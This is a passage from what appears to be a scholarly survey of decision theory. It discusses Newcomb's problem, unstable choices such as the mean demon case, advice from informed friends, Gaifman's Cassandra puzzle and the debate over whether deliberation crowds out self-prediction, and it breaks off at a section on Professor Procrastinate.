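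Armendt uses the same account to answer a well-known objection to CDT from Andy Egan. A woman is wondering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him would be worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot and doubts that she will shoot, so under CDT she should shoot. But most people who shoot have a brain lesion that also makes them miss, and Egan thinks shooting would be plainly irrational. Armendt replies that shooting was right under CDT only given her initial beliefs. Once she leans towards shooting, she has evidence that she will miss, and under CDT she should then refrain. An oracle that recommended shooting based on her original beliefs would be giving out-of-date advice.

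William Harper suggested randomising. If Death can't foresee how a coin will land, then tossing one to choose between Damascus and Aleppo is ratifiable. Weirich and Armendt point out that a story can rule this out by penalising anyone who randomises.

Weirich's own rule doesn't require ratifiability. It rejects an option only if an agent who had chosen it would prefer to switch to another, and no series of such switches would lead her back. It then recommends whichever remaining option is worth most to an agent who chooses it. With the mean demon, an agent who chooses either box would prefer the other, so the rule rejects neither. It recommends B, which is worth $910 to an agent who chooses it, against $10 for the other box. In Newcomb's problem it rejects one-boxing, because a one-boxer would prefer to take both boxes and nothing would lead her back. But many causal decision theorists would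 not accept a rule that ranks the remaining options in this way. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, explores an appeal to risk aversion, which would favour B because B always pays at least $900. He still regards the right causalist response to pure instability as an open problem.

Another response is that the agent has no rational choice, as with Adam and Mr Z. Raleigh notes in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* that Jeffrey and Sorensen suggested a rational agent can escape the problem by refusing to accept that such an unstable situation applies to her. This is plausible for the $900 version, since she may well doubt that anybody could predict her more than 95% of the time, but it is much less plausible without the bonus.

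Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, makes this point with two boxes, no bonus, and a predictor who only has to do better than chance, as a friend might. Pruss begins with the plausible principle that it is irrational to make a decision if learning that you have made it immediately makes it rational to regret it. The principle supports two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, since a one-boxer regrets leaving the $1,000 as soon as she has decided. But with the friend's boxes, whichever box the agent chooses, she will think the money is probably in the other one. So either both choices are irrational or the principle is false, and Pruss is inclined to think the principle is false.

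He suggests a weaker principle, on which learning that you have *rationally* made a decision never immediately requires you to regret it. He then calls each choice of box neither rational nor irrational, so the weaker principle doesn't apply. This also weakens the argument about Newcomb's problem, so that it shows only that one-boxing isn't rational and no longer supports two-boxing.

The principle Pruss rejects doesn't depend on how much the agent regrets her choice. With the $900 bonus, an agent who has decided on B thinks she would have done $80 better with A, while one who has decided on A thinks she would have done $1,880 better with B. It would be odd to treat these regrets as equally strong objections. B seems the better advice, but the adviser should warn her that she will wish she had taken A.

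### Does "you ought to" add a reason?

Suppose the oracle tells the rescuer that the miners are in A and adds, "So you ought to block A." The ten lives already give her a reason to block it. If the "ought" gave her another, she would be counting the lives twice. More plausibly, the "ought" sums up the reasons, so it is useful mainly to someone who doesn't know them. If the oracle gives only its verdict, she can infer from it where the miners are.

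Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, provide a good test of this. If you ought to go to Paris, you ought to go to France. In the same way, if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuer objectively ought to block A, so she objectively ought to block *a* shaft. The same follows if they are in B. She therefore knows, without any oracle, that she objectively ought to block a shaft. But if she acts on this knowledge by picking one at random, she will save five miners on average, instead of the nine she would save by blocking neither. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that objective "oughts" have no authority of their own, even when we know them, and that our knowledge of objective *value* should guide us instead.

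They contrast the miners with a hundred climbers trapped by an avalanche. The climbers are in cave C, but the leader of the rescue team thinks they are equally likely to be in cave D. If the team goes to C first, it saves all 100 with snowmobiles and 90 without. If it goes to D first, it saves 50 with snowmobiles and 40 without. The leader objectively ought to send snowmobiles, and this time he should act on that knowledge, because snowmobiles save ten more people wherever the team goes first. "Send snowmobiles" is good advice even from someone who doesn't know which cave to try, but "Block a shaft" is not good advice from someone who doesn't know which shaft to block.

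*Monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020), a blog reply to Muñoz and Spencer, denies that the rescuer objectively ought to block a shaft if she would in fact block the wrong one. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate raises a similar problem. He ought to accept an invitation to review a book and write the review, but if he accepted he would never write it, so perhaps he ought not to accept. Muñoz and Spencer answer that an omniscient being would advise the rescuer to block a shaft in advising her to block the right one. The blog post replies that the more specific advice changes her circumstances. This seems right, since she learns where to put the sandbags only if she is told which shaft to block. If the post is right, the rescuer doesn't know that she objectively ought to block a shaft, and the case no longer shows that such knowledge lacks authority.

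Many philosophers think that rationality requires us to do what we believe we ought to do. This "ought" must be the one that concludes deliberation rather than the objective one, because the rescuer rationally leaves both shafts open while believing that she objectively ought not to. If an oracle convinces her that she ought to block A in the sense that concludes deliberation, it is irrational for her to keep that belief and not block A.

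It doesn't follow that the belief gives her a reason. Suppose she miscalculates and concludes that she ought to toss a coin and block a shaft. She would be inconsistent if she then didn't toss it, but her mistake doesn't give her a reason to gamble with ten lives. She can restore consistency just as well by redoing the calculation.

The philosopher Michael Titelbaum argues that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves irrational. Suppose rationality requires the rescuer to intend to leave both shafts open, but permits her to believe that this intention is irrational. If she met every requirement and held that belief, she would have an intention she considered irrational. Titelbaum thinks no one can rationally be in that state, so rationality can't permit the belief. On this view, telling a perfectly rational rescuer "On your evidence, block neither" doesn't help her, because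 she already had sufficient grounds to believe it. Only someone whose reasoning is mistaken or unfinished needs to be told.

Titelbaum's critics think that someone can reasonably be misled about rationality, for example by a respected teacher who defends the wrong theory with good arguments. On his demanding view, if one decision theory is correct about the mean demon, then experts who have spent careers defending its rivals are irrational to believe them. A critic can reject this consequence by giving up the requirement that supports the argument and allowing that it may sometimes be rational to do what one reasonably but mistakenly believes is irrational. The oracle's verdict would then be evidence to a careful agent who had followed the wrong teacher.

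The listener must also know what kind of "ought" the oracle is using. Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, discusses Peter Graham's view that the "ought" in "Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug" is one of rationality. Graham compares this to the "ought" the devil might use in concluding that he ought to cause a plague instead of an earthquake because the plague would bring more suffering. Smith objects that Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug even if she doesn't care about morality. Graham later revised his view to refer to the goals Jill ought ideally to have, but Smith answers that these must be *moral* goals, which makes the "ought" moral. An oracle could truthfully tell the devil that he ought, given his goals, to choose the plague, but that would give a decent listener no reason to help him.

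Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual* that if knowing what we ought to do is knowing a fact, it does not settle what to do. The rescuer might accept the oracle's verdict as true and still ask whether to follow it. Her question makes sense if the oracle meant "ought" in a sense she doesn't care about. But if it meant the "ought" that answers her question about what to do, it is hard to see what she is still asking.

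## Knowing in advance what an informed friend would advise

If an agent already knows what an oracle would tell her, she doesn't need to hear it. In Newcomb's problem, this seems to give a short argument for taking both boxes. Suppose the opaque box has a glass back, and a friend who wants you to leave with as much money as possible sits behind it. She can see whether the $1,000,000 is there, but she can't communicate with you. Whatever she sees, she would advise you to take both boxes. If the money is there, you will get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, you will get $1,000 instead of nothing. You know this in advance, so it seems you should take both boxes without hearing from her.

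### People behind the glass

Nozick used an observer like this in 1974, when he commented on readers' letters about the problem for *Scientific American*. Gardner published the comments in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. The physicist Mohan Kalelkar had suggested that the box might be neither full nor empty until the player opens it, much as an electron may not have gone through one slit or the other. Nozick replied by imagining that the far side of the box is transparent and that someone stares into it for a week before the choice. This doesn't seem to change what the player should do, although the observer can see whether the money is there. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) puts the player's wife behind the glass, and she wants him to take both boxes.

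In 1974, George Schlesinger also favoured taking both boxes. According to an online article called *Newcomb's Problem*, his reason was that voluntary choices are inherently unpredictable. The friend's advice doesn't depend on this claim, since she would still recommend both boxes if the predictor had never made a mistake.

Gaifman imagines a player called Eve, whose family and friends can see into the opaque box and all want her to take both boxes. He grants that she knows what they would advise, but if she follows that advice, she will find the opaque box empty. They can't tell her what they see, so in his view they might as well be on another planet, and Eve should go by her own evidence, which is that people who take one box get rich. A two-boxer can answer that Eve doesn't need to know what her friends and family see, because she already knows what they would advise.

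### When to follow advice you haven't heard

The argument relies on the principle that you should do an act if a better-informed adviser who shares your aims would recommend it in every possible state. The states have to be ones that your act doesn't affect. Spencer and Wells (2017), in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe a trustworthy extortionist who will smash a moviegoer's windscreen unless she pays him $10. Whether the windscreen ends up broken or intact, she would be $10 richer if she hadn't paid. But paying keeps it intact, and a new one costs $1,000, so a sensible friend would tell her to pay.

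Nozick gives a case where the principle seems clearly right. A man knows that his father was one of two men, only one of whom carried a gene for a disease that kills people in their thirties. The same gene produces a tendency towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. A doctor who had tested him would recommend the academic life whatever the result, since his career can't change his genes. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball because that choice would be evidence that he doesn't have the gene.

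He also warns that this case can't settle Newcomb's problem on its own. Whatever makes one case harder than the other might also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who uses the comparison must explain why Newcomb's problem is less clear without giving a reason to decide it differently.

Sometimes you should do what an informed adviser would never recommend, so a stronger principle that forbids this is false. Someone who knew where the miners were would always tell the rescuer to block one of the shafts, but she ought to block neither. Spencer and Wells describe a commuter with a similar choice between a ferry and two highways. Each day one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but he doesn't know which. He also thinks other commuters reason as he does, so whichever highway he picks will probably be the crowded one. He should take the ferry, even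 though a friend with a traffic report would never recommend it.

The rescuer and the commuter don't know which option the adviser would name, and a wrong guess would have bad consequences. In Newcomb's problem, you already know the adviser would tell you to take both boxes. You don't know how much you will get by doing so, but you know it is $1,000 more than you would get by taking one.

### Advice about only part of an act

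The principle can still go wrong if the advice that stays the same covers only part of what you must do. In another case from Spencer and Wells, an agent presses a white or a black button with either hand. A predictor has assigned $100 to the button she expects the agent not to press and nothing to the other. Using the right hand adds $5. She is right about 90% of right-handed presses, but only 50% of left-handed ones.

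A friend who knew where the money was would always say "use your right hand", but she would also say which button to press. Without that information, a right-handed press pays 0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5 = $15 on average, while a left-handed press pays 0.5 × $100 = $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that the agent should use her left hand. Like "Block a shaft", "Use your right hand" is good advice only with the missing detail added, whereas "Take both boxes" is already complete.

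Their verdict contradicts standard causal decision theory (CDT). Pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, wherever the money is, so under CDT the agent should use her right hand. If Spencer and Wells are willing to give up $5 for better results, why won't they give up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem?

They give two answers. The first is that every button-presser has the same $105 available, whereas one-boxers usually have more money available than two-boxers do. One-boxers will claim credit for the extra money, as before. The second, more persuasive answer is that once the agent is confident which button she will press with her right hand, she is also confident that the money is behind the other one. A two-boxer, by contrast, can be confident both that she will take both boxes and that taking both pays more than taking one.

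A similar instability can arise even when you know what the friend would say. Spencer and Wells imagine four boxes. The middle two visibly contain $9 each, one of the outer boxes contains $10, and the other is empty. The $10 is in the outer right box if the predictor foresaw the agent taking either box on the left, and in the outer left box if the predictor foresaw her taking either box on the right. An agent who expects to take the middle-left box can tell that a friend would recommend the outer right box. But once she decides to follow that advice, she should expect the $10 to be in the outer left box. Spencer and Wells think she should take one of the $9 boxes.

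You also have to be able to work out what the adviser would say. Spencer and Wells describe a firefighter who has calculated how good it would be to enter a building by each of three doors, but has lost her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the others scored 0 and 10, but not which was which. In one version, the right-hand door is better than the others wherever the residents are, so an informed colleague would always recommend it. The firefighter has no time to work this out, and Spencer and Wells think she should use the middle door.

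The principle therefore needs to be amended. The adviser must recommend the same complete option in every state, and you must know which option that is, both before and after you decide to take it. Newcomb's problem meets all of these conditions.

### Knowing what is objectively best

Spencer and Wells turn this into an argument about the objective ought. People usually can't follow it, because they don't know which act is best given all the facts. But a player in Newcomb's problem knows that taking both boxes is best, and deciding to take both doesn't undermine this knowledge. They argue that when an agent has such stable knowledge, rationality requires her to do what is objectively best. Brian Hedden's statement of the idea behind causal decision theory, that we should promote options that *would* have good outcomes, also supports deferring to the friend, who can see exactly what each option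 would pay.

Arif Ahmed, who takes one box, thinks the best argument for two-boxing needs the broader principle that an option is irrational if you know it leaves you worse off, in your situation, than some identifiable alternative would have. In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he argues that the corresponding principle for *sequences* of choices is false, and that there is no good reason to accept one principle without the other.

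An invented example shows how sequences cause trouble. After choosing her boxes, but before opening them, a player must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet on "right" wins $1,000 or loses $3,000, and a bet on "wrong" wins $3,000 or loses $1,000. Her total winnings are then:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $1,001,000 | −$3,000 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $999,000 | $3,000 |
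| Both boxes, bet "right" | $998,000 | $2,000 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $1,004,000 | $0 |

A player who has taken both boxes is 99% sure that the predictor was right, so she should bet "right". But she would have been $1,000 better off, whatever the box contains, if she had taken one box and bet "wrong". Anyone who calls every sequence of choices that does worse in this way irrational must say the same of two-boxers who bet sensibly. The friend would always recommend betting "wrong", because she would also tell the player which boxes to take to make the predictor wrong, so this recommendation, like "use your right hand", is only part of her advice.

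Spencer and Wells reply that they don't need Ahmed's principle. They reject it even for single choices, because it would forbid the left-handed press and the sure $9. Their own argument applies only when the agent has stable knowledge of which option is best. In the betting example, no row is best in both columns, so their argument doesn't apply if the player chooses a whole sequence at once. If she makes the choices separately, they would apply causal decision theory to each.

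Ahmed also suggested to them that one-boxers could use a different standard for what is objectively best. The usual standard values an act using all the facts that the act has no causal influence over. Ahmed's suggestion uses only the facts that the act gives no *evidence* about. This excludes the contents of the opaque box, so in effect it replaces the friend with an adviser who hasn't looked inside. She would recommend one box. (If she knew that the predictor had made one of her rare mistakes, she would recommend both.)

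Spencer and Wells think this standard gives the wrong answers elsewhere. Suppose there are three boxes in a row. The left one is empty, the middle one contains $9, and the right one contains $10, but the player doesn't know which side box has the $10. Given all the facts, taking the right box is clearly best. But suppose she thinks she is slightly intuitive, so that choosing a side box is weak evidence that the $10 is in it. Ahmed's standard then excludes the location of the $10, so it makes the middle box objectively best. It is hard to believe that her opinion of her own intuition could make $9 objectively better than $10.

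A one-boxer would do better to grant that taking both boxes is objectively best, but deny that rationality always requires you to do what you know is objectively best. Spencer and Wells think everyone should accept this requirement. A one-boxer who rejects it needs another way to judge the friend's advice.

### Whose friends see the money?

Suppose 100 players follow the friend's advice and 100 ignore it, and the predictor is right about 99 players in each group. Then 99 of the players who follow the advice have friends who see an empty box, while 99 of those who ignore it have friends who see $1,000,000. The friends all give the same advice, but the players who follow it leave with $11,000 on average and those who ignore it leave with $990,000, so the one-boxer concludes that the advice is bad.

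The two-boxer replies that these results don't bear on what any of the friends should say. A friend's advice can't change what is already in the opaque box, so whether the friend sees that it is full or empty, the player will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

Chloe and Erica, the two-boxer and the one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, disagree in the same way. Chloe ends up holding that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have paid more on average in the situations people face when they make that choice. With the 99% predictor, the averages are:

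| | In the situations two-boxers face | In the situations one-boxers face |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |
| Take one box | $10,000 | $990,000 |

Chloe compares the figures within each column, as the friend does, and finds that taking both always pays $1,000 more. Erica compares the average winnings of the two kinds of player, which are $11,000 for those who take both and $990,000 for those who take only one.

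If the friend in Erica's comparison can speak, an evidential decision theorist who listens will learn what is in the box and take both boxes, whether it is full or empty. If the predictor is just as reliable about players who listen, she expects $11,000 from listening and $990,000 from staying ignorant and taking one box. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to stop an honest friend from telling her something useful. Two-boxers find this absurd, since the friend's words don't change what is in the box. One-boxers can reply that players who listen do leave with less.

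The friend's advice also raises a question for two-boxers. Before the predictor makes her forecast, the same friend would advise you to become someone who will later ignore the friend's advice, for the same reason that a CDT agent accepts a binding commitment to take one box. Two-boxers see no conflict, because this earlier advice is about what kind of person to become, not which boxes to take.

The dispute is therefore over whether to judge advice separately for each possible state of the world or by the results of being someone who follows it. Comparing people who follow the advice with those who ignore it can mislead. In Nozick's case, men who ignore the doctor and play baseball tend to live longer, but only because fewer of them have the gene. A one-boxer can instead count only the results that a tendency to follow or ignore advice produces. A tendency to take one box leads the predictor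 to fill the box, but a tendency to ignore the doctor doesn't remove the gene. This meets Nozick's demand for a relevant difference between the cases. A two-boxer will say that it only gives you a reason to want the tendency before the forecast, and that once the friend is looking at the box, it is too late to benefit from it.

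## Advice combined with a forecast that it will be ignored

An adviser can tell an agent both what she should do and what she will do. If the two differ, the agent can follow the advice only by making the forecast false. Gaifman named this puzzle after Cassandra, the prophet whom Apollo condemned to be disbelieved. Cassandra warns people against disastrous acts, knowing they will go ahead anyway.

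### Cassandra and the loan

In Gaifman's modern version, Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 at short notice and promises to repay it within a couple of weeks, with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree until she meets Cassandra at a party. Cassandra knows them both and has a good record of predicting people's behaviour. She advises Eve not to lend the money, because Clive probably won't keep his promise. She also predicts that Eve, being a good soul, will lend it anyway.

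Not lending has a value of 0 for Eve. The table gives the possible results of lending.

| If Eve lends | Value to Eve | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clive repays only the loan | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Clive repays nothing | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Lending is worth 8.9 under Eve's probabilities and −3.3 under Cassandra's. Eve respects Cassandra's record, so she gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8 and her own earlier opinion a weight of 0.2. Lending is then worth 0.2 × 8.9 + 0.8 × (−3.3) = −0.86, so she should refuse.

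But if Eve refuses, Cassandra's forecast is false and her record gets worse. Suppose her weight falls to 0.7. Lending is now worth 0.3 × 8.9 + 0.7 × (−3.3) = 0.36, so it seems Eve should have lent the money. If Eve lends it instead, the forecast comes true and Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8. Lending is then worth less than −0.86, so it seems Eve should have refused.

With these figures, the loop arises only if a single forecast can move Cassandra's weight across about 0.73, where lending is worth exactly 0. An adviser with a weight of 0.95 would probably stay above that threshold after one mistake. But the puzzle doesn't depend on this way of combining opinions. Gaifman also imagines an Eve who follows anybody who has been right at least 80% of the time in five or more predictions, and otherwise follows her own inclination, which is to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of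 eight. If Eve refuses, the record becomes seven out of nine, or 78%, so Cassandra no longer counts as an expert and Eve should have lent. If Eve lends, the record becomes eight out of nine, or 89%, so Cassandra is still an expert and Eve should have followed her advice to refuse.

Eve runs into difficulty because she judges her choice by Cassandra's record, which she judges in turn by that same choice. Unlike a contrarian, she does not want to prove anyone wrong.

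### Jonah, who expects to be believed

Gaifman contrasts Cassandra with Jonah, a prophet who knew that people would believe him. Jonah gives you advice and adds, "And I know you'll take my advice." Taking it improves his record, which seems to give you another reason to take it. Gaifman points out that this reason might even be decisive.

Suppose Jonah gives Eve the same advice and probabilities as Cassandra, but predicts that she will follow the advice, and Eve gives him a weight of only 0.7. At that weight, lending is worth 0.36, so she should lend. But if she refuses, his prediction about her comes true. If this raises his weight to 0.8, lending is worth −0.86 and her refusal looks right. If she lends, his weight falls and lending looks even better. Each choice gives Eve evidence in its favor, as did each of the two assumptions about whether it was rational to pay $11 for the second box.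 It would be absurd if Jonah could strengthen the case for his advice just by predicting that Eve would follow it.

### Leaving the forecast out

Gaifman's solution is to exclude a forecast of Eve's choice from her own deliberation about that choice. The forecast is an ordinary statement, and anyone else may use it or bet on it. But Eve can't treat Cassandra's reliability as a reason for her choice and also treat the choice as evidence of that reliability. This applies his rule that an agent's reasons may not refer to her own choosing.

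Eve therefore leaves Cassandra's weight at 0.8 and refuses to lend. The failed forecast will count against Cassandra the next time Eve consults her. Eve may also wonder why Cassandra told her something so useless, and trust her less for it. Gaifman allows this because Eve would be judging Cassandra's behaviour rather than using what she said as a forecast.

He also states the rule in terms of probability. An event is a **given-world event** if the agent judges that her choice has no bearing on it. She must treat such an event as probabilistically independent of her choice, so if *Y* is a given-world event and *X* is one of her choices, the probability of *Y* given *X* must equal the probability of *Y*.

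Otherwise, her beliefs about the world would limit what she could expect herself to do. Suppose Eve thinks there is a 50% chance that Clive is honest, but only a 30% chance if she lends him the money. The 50% must be a weighted average of 30% and the chance that he is honest if she refuses, which can't exceed 100%, so she is at most 71% likely to lend. She has drawn this conclusion about her own choice from facts that her choice doesn't affect. Gaifman's rule forbids her to use such a conclusion in deciding.

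The decision rule can change what Eve should do. Under EDT, the original case has no loop. Lending would be evidence that Cassandra is reliable, so it is worth less than −0.86, while refusing is worth 0. Eve should therefore refuse, as she should under Gaifman's rule. But suppose Cassandra starts with a weight of 0.7, which a successful forecast would raise to 0.8. Gaifman's rule uses Cassandra's present record, which makes lending worth 0.36, so Eve should lend. Under EDT, lending is worth −0.86 because it would be bad news about Clive, so she should refuse. Refusing for that reason looks like the mistake of the man who overate to avoid evidence of a disease, because it doesn't change how honest Clive is.

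Gaifman also claims that an Eve who follows his rule has no rational ground for regret. This is harder to accept, because following the rule does not guarantee that she will be pleased with her choice afterwards. After refusing, she knows that Cassandra misjudged her. If Clive asks again the next day, she may take this into account, since Gaifman lets agents refer freely to their past choices. With Cassandra's weight at 0.7, she should now lend him the money, though she has learned nothing new about him directly. She could have foreseen all this the day before.

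### A friend who calculates faster

A forecast of your choice sometimes seems usable. In another of Gaifman's examples, you have settled your preferences and estimates and only need to finish calculating whether A or B is better. You calculate reliably but slowly. A friend who knows all your figures and calculates faster tells you, "I know you'll choose A," so you stop calculating and choose A.

Gaifman sees nothing wrong with this. You had already decided to take whichever option the calculation favoured, and you relied on your friend to do the calculation. You didn't choose A to make her forecast true.

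This is a good answer, but it depends on why the friend expects you to choose A. Suppose you often confuse plus and minus signs, and she expects you to do so again. "You'll choose A" may then be true even though the correct calculation favours B, so you shouldn't rely on it. Checking afterwards whether she was right wouldn't help, because if you do whatever she forecasts, she will be right whichever option she names. Her forecast is useful only if you can learn the result of the correct calculation from it, in which case she could just as well have said "A has the higher value." Eve can't learn this from Cassandra's forecast, because Cassandra expects Eve to do the opposite of what she recommends.

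Gaifman treats forecasts of a coin toss in the same way. If Eve decides to toss a coin and Cassandra forecasts heads, Eve may suspect that the coin is biased and pick another coin. She has already chosen to toss a coin, and the forecast is about how it will land. He extends this to someone estimating her chance of accepting a job offer. He thinks we can describe her as having handed the decision to a partner who acts on feeling and whose habits she knows well. This preserves the rule, but the description seems strained if she is still comparing salaries.

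### The cost in Newcomb's problem

Gaifman's rule also affects arguments for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, such as the argument that two similar players should cooperate because they will probably make the same choice. Gaifman replies that similarity doesn't make their choices depend on each other. If two identical coins each land heads 90% of the time and are tossed in separate rooms, they will match in 82% of tosses, but knowing how one landed doesn't help predict the other. We would need strong evidence of a correlation before treating one player's choice as evidence of the other's.

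Gaifman thinks Eve can have such evidence in Newcomb's problem, because she has seen one-boxers get rich in many rounds. He sets the predictor aside because Eve can't use a forecast of her own choice.

If the contents of the box are a given-world event, Eve must ignore this pattern and take both boxes. Spohn's account of decision-making in *Strategic Rationality* similarly requires an event to be probabilistically independent of any later act. This treats the contents as a given-world event, because the predictor filled or emptied the box before Eve chose.

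Gaifman thinks Eve should take one box. To allow this, he has to deny that the contents of the boxes are a given-world event, although they are already fixed. He describes this as a conflict between causality and agency in which "agency wins". A two-boxer will think this is a lot to concede to avoid a circle in Eve's reasoning.

It also weakens the solution to Cassandra's puzzle. Suppose the records show that borrowers nearly always default on people who lend against Cassandra's advice, while the borrowers refused by others nearly always turn out to be honest. If a long enough record can show that Eve's choice has a bearing on a box filled yesterday, it seems it could also show that her choice has a bearing on Clive's honesty. Gaifman admits that determining which events are given can be tricky. To apply his rule, we must already know what the choice has a bearing on, and one-boxers and two-boxers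 disagree about that.

### Can a deliberating agent predict her own choice?

Gaifman's rule implies that while Eve is deciding whether to lend the money, she shouldn't use any estimate of how likely she is to lend it. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn had already defended a similar view, which Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes two versions of this view. On the weak version, an agent who is choosing doesn't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of her options, while on the strong version she doesn't assign them any probabilities at all.

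The weak version is plausible, because someone who is certain what she will do seems to have nothing left to decide. Schwarz (2020) explains in *Objects of Choice* that standard models treat making a choice as becoming certain of the chosen option. But there seems to be no reason why an agent who hasn't decided yet can't think she is 70% likely to lend.

One answer appeals to responsibility. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who has come into some money and announces that he will gamble it away, though he agrees that spending it on repairs would be better. He says he is only predicting what he will do, as anyone who knows him would. He seems to be treating his own conduct as something to speculate about when it is his to decide. But the belief itself need not be a mistake. If he is likely to gamble tonight, he could use that forecast sensibly by giving the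 money to his sister this afternoon. Levi allows this too, since he doesn't object to predicting one's *future* choices.

### The betting argument

Levi and Spohn also argue from betting. Suppose a bet pays a fixed stake if an event happens. Your **betting rate** for the event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet, divided by the stake. If that price is $7 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains, your betting rate for rain is 0.7. Many decision theorists identify this rate with your probability for rain.

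The method breaks down if you can decide whether the event happens. Suppose lending is worth −0.86 to Eve, and someone offers her a bet that she will lend. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, she gains 2 by winning, which outweighs the loss from lending, so she should take the bet and lend. If it costs 1 and pays 1.5, she gains only 0.5, so she should decline the bet and refuse Clive. The price is 2/3 of the payout in both cases. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, Spohn argues that Eve has no betting rate for lending because whether she accepts depends on the size of the gain rather than the odds.

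Levi's version goes further. Eve is offered a bet that pays 10 if she refuses to lend. She already wants to refuse, and refusing guarantees that she wins, so she should be willing to pay any price up to 10 for the bet. This makes her betting rate 1. If this is her probability, she is certain that she will refuse, and by the weak version, lending was never one of her options. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the only options anyone ever has are the rational ones, and principles of rational choice never rule anything out. Levi thinks we should avoid this result by denying that Eve has a probability for refusing.

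Rabinowicz objects that Eve would pay nearly 10 only if she were sure she would go through with refusing. If she suspects that she will weaken when Clive looks at her, she should keep her money. Being willing to do two things together doesn't make her willing to do either on its own. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes.

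Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that Eve chooses the bet and the refusal as a package, so she has no room for such doubts. If she can't control whether she refuses, she may well assign a probability to refusing, but then she isn't deliberating about it.

By this stage Rabinowicz and Levi disagree less than they seem to. Rabinowicz grants that if probabilities are always betting rates, Eve has none for her own options. He concludes that they aren't always betting rates, because offering her a bet on what she will do changes how likely she is to do it. This seems right. If a thermometer warmed the water it measured, the water would still have a temperature. Levi says that his argument always depended on identifying probabilities with betting rates. He no longer needs to show that Eve can't have a probability for refusing, only that it would be useless to her.

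Rabinowicz describes a bet that could in principle measure Eve's probability that she will lend. Eve agrees on a price now, and the other party will later tell her whether she must buy the bet or sell it. She has no idea which, so the agreement gives her no reason to lend or to refuse. Suppose the bet pays 10 if she lends, and she thinks she is 70% likely to lend. At a price of 7, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0, but at a price of 6, buying is worth 1 and selling is worth −1. If she judges the agreement by its worst case, she will accept only a price of 7, which reveals her probability. Rabinowicz admits that we could hardly ever arrange this.

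### What would such probabilities be for?

Spohn argues more simply that an agent should choose the act she likes best, however probable it is that she will choose it, so the probability plays no part in her decision. Rabinowicz gives three replies. Eve may have had good evidence yesterday that she would lend today, and it is odd to make her discard it merely because she has started to deliberate. If she is unlikely to take an unattractive option, she may also have reason not to waste time considering it. And in a case such as Death in Damascus, the man's growing belief that he will go to one city explains why the other starts to look safer.

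Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) adds that the strong version would leave gaps in an agent's probabilities every time she deliberated. These gaps would cause a problem for the usual definition of conditional probability, which divides the probability of two things together by the probability of one of them. If Eve has no probability for lending, this formula gives her no probability of losing her money *given* that she lends. Rabinowicz thinks we can avoid the problem by taking conditional probabilities as basic.

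James Joyce also rejects the slogan, but for a reason Levi might have welcomed. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argues that an agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. However accurate Cassandra has been, Eve can make it certain that she will refuse by deciding to refuse. She is free to believe what she likes about her own act because her belief follows her decision. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and the slogan's defenders disagree mostly about how to use words such as "belief" and "prediction". Both sides think that Eve answers "Will I lend?" by considering whether *to* lend.

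Levi thinks the dispute has large consequences for decision theory. He argues that Newcomb's problem gives the probability of each choice given the prediction, whereas an agent following EDT needs the probability of each prediction given her choice. To calculate the second from the first, she needs a probability for the prediction itself. Together, these figures determine a probability for her own choice, which the strong version forbids. But we can instead stipulate that the predictor correctly foresees 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. EDT then needs no probability for the agent's choice. The dominance argument for taking two boxes doesn't need one either, so the two still conflict.

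The strong version would make more difference in the mean demon case, where the demon puts $1,000 in the box he expects the agent to leave behind and adds $900 to box B. CDT's ranking of the boxes depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to take each one, so if she can't assign those probabilities, CDT can't compare the boxes.

Gaifman's less restrictive rule allows an agent to have probabilities for her own choices, provided they don't influence her deliberation. If she thinks that her choice has no bearing on where the demon put the money, she keeps whatever opinion she had about its location before she began to deliberate. If she thought the two boxes equally likely to hold it, she takes B for the bonus, without repeatedly changing her mind. But she must ignore the demon's 99% record to do so, and if she had begun 98% sure that the money was in A, she would have taken A under the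 same rule.

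## Deriving what you should do from what someone would do

Gaifman and Levi both let an agent use forecasts of her *later* choices when she decides what to do now. How far those choices affect what she ought to do is a separate question. Professor Procrastinate became the standard test case after *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) used him to defend actualism. Holly Smith, who also described Harry and his patient with the tremor, published the original version of the case in 1978.

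If Procrastinate accepts the invitation to review a book, he will never write the review, although he is the best person for the job and nothing prevents him from writing it. We can give his three courses of action these values:

| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| Accept and write the review | 10 |
| Decline, so that someone less suitable writes it | 5 |
| Accept and never write it | 0 |

### Actualism and possibilism

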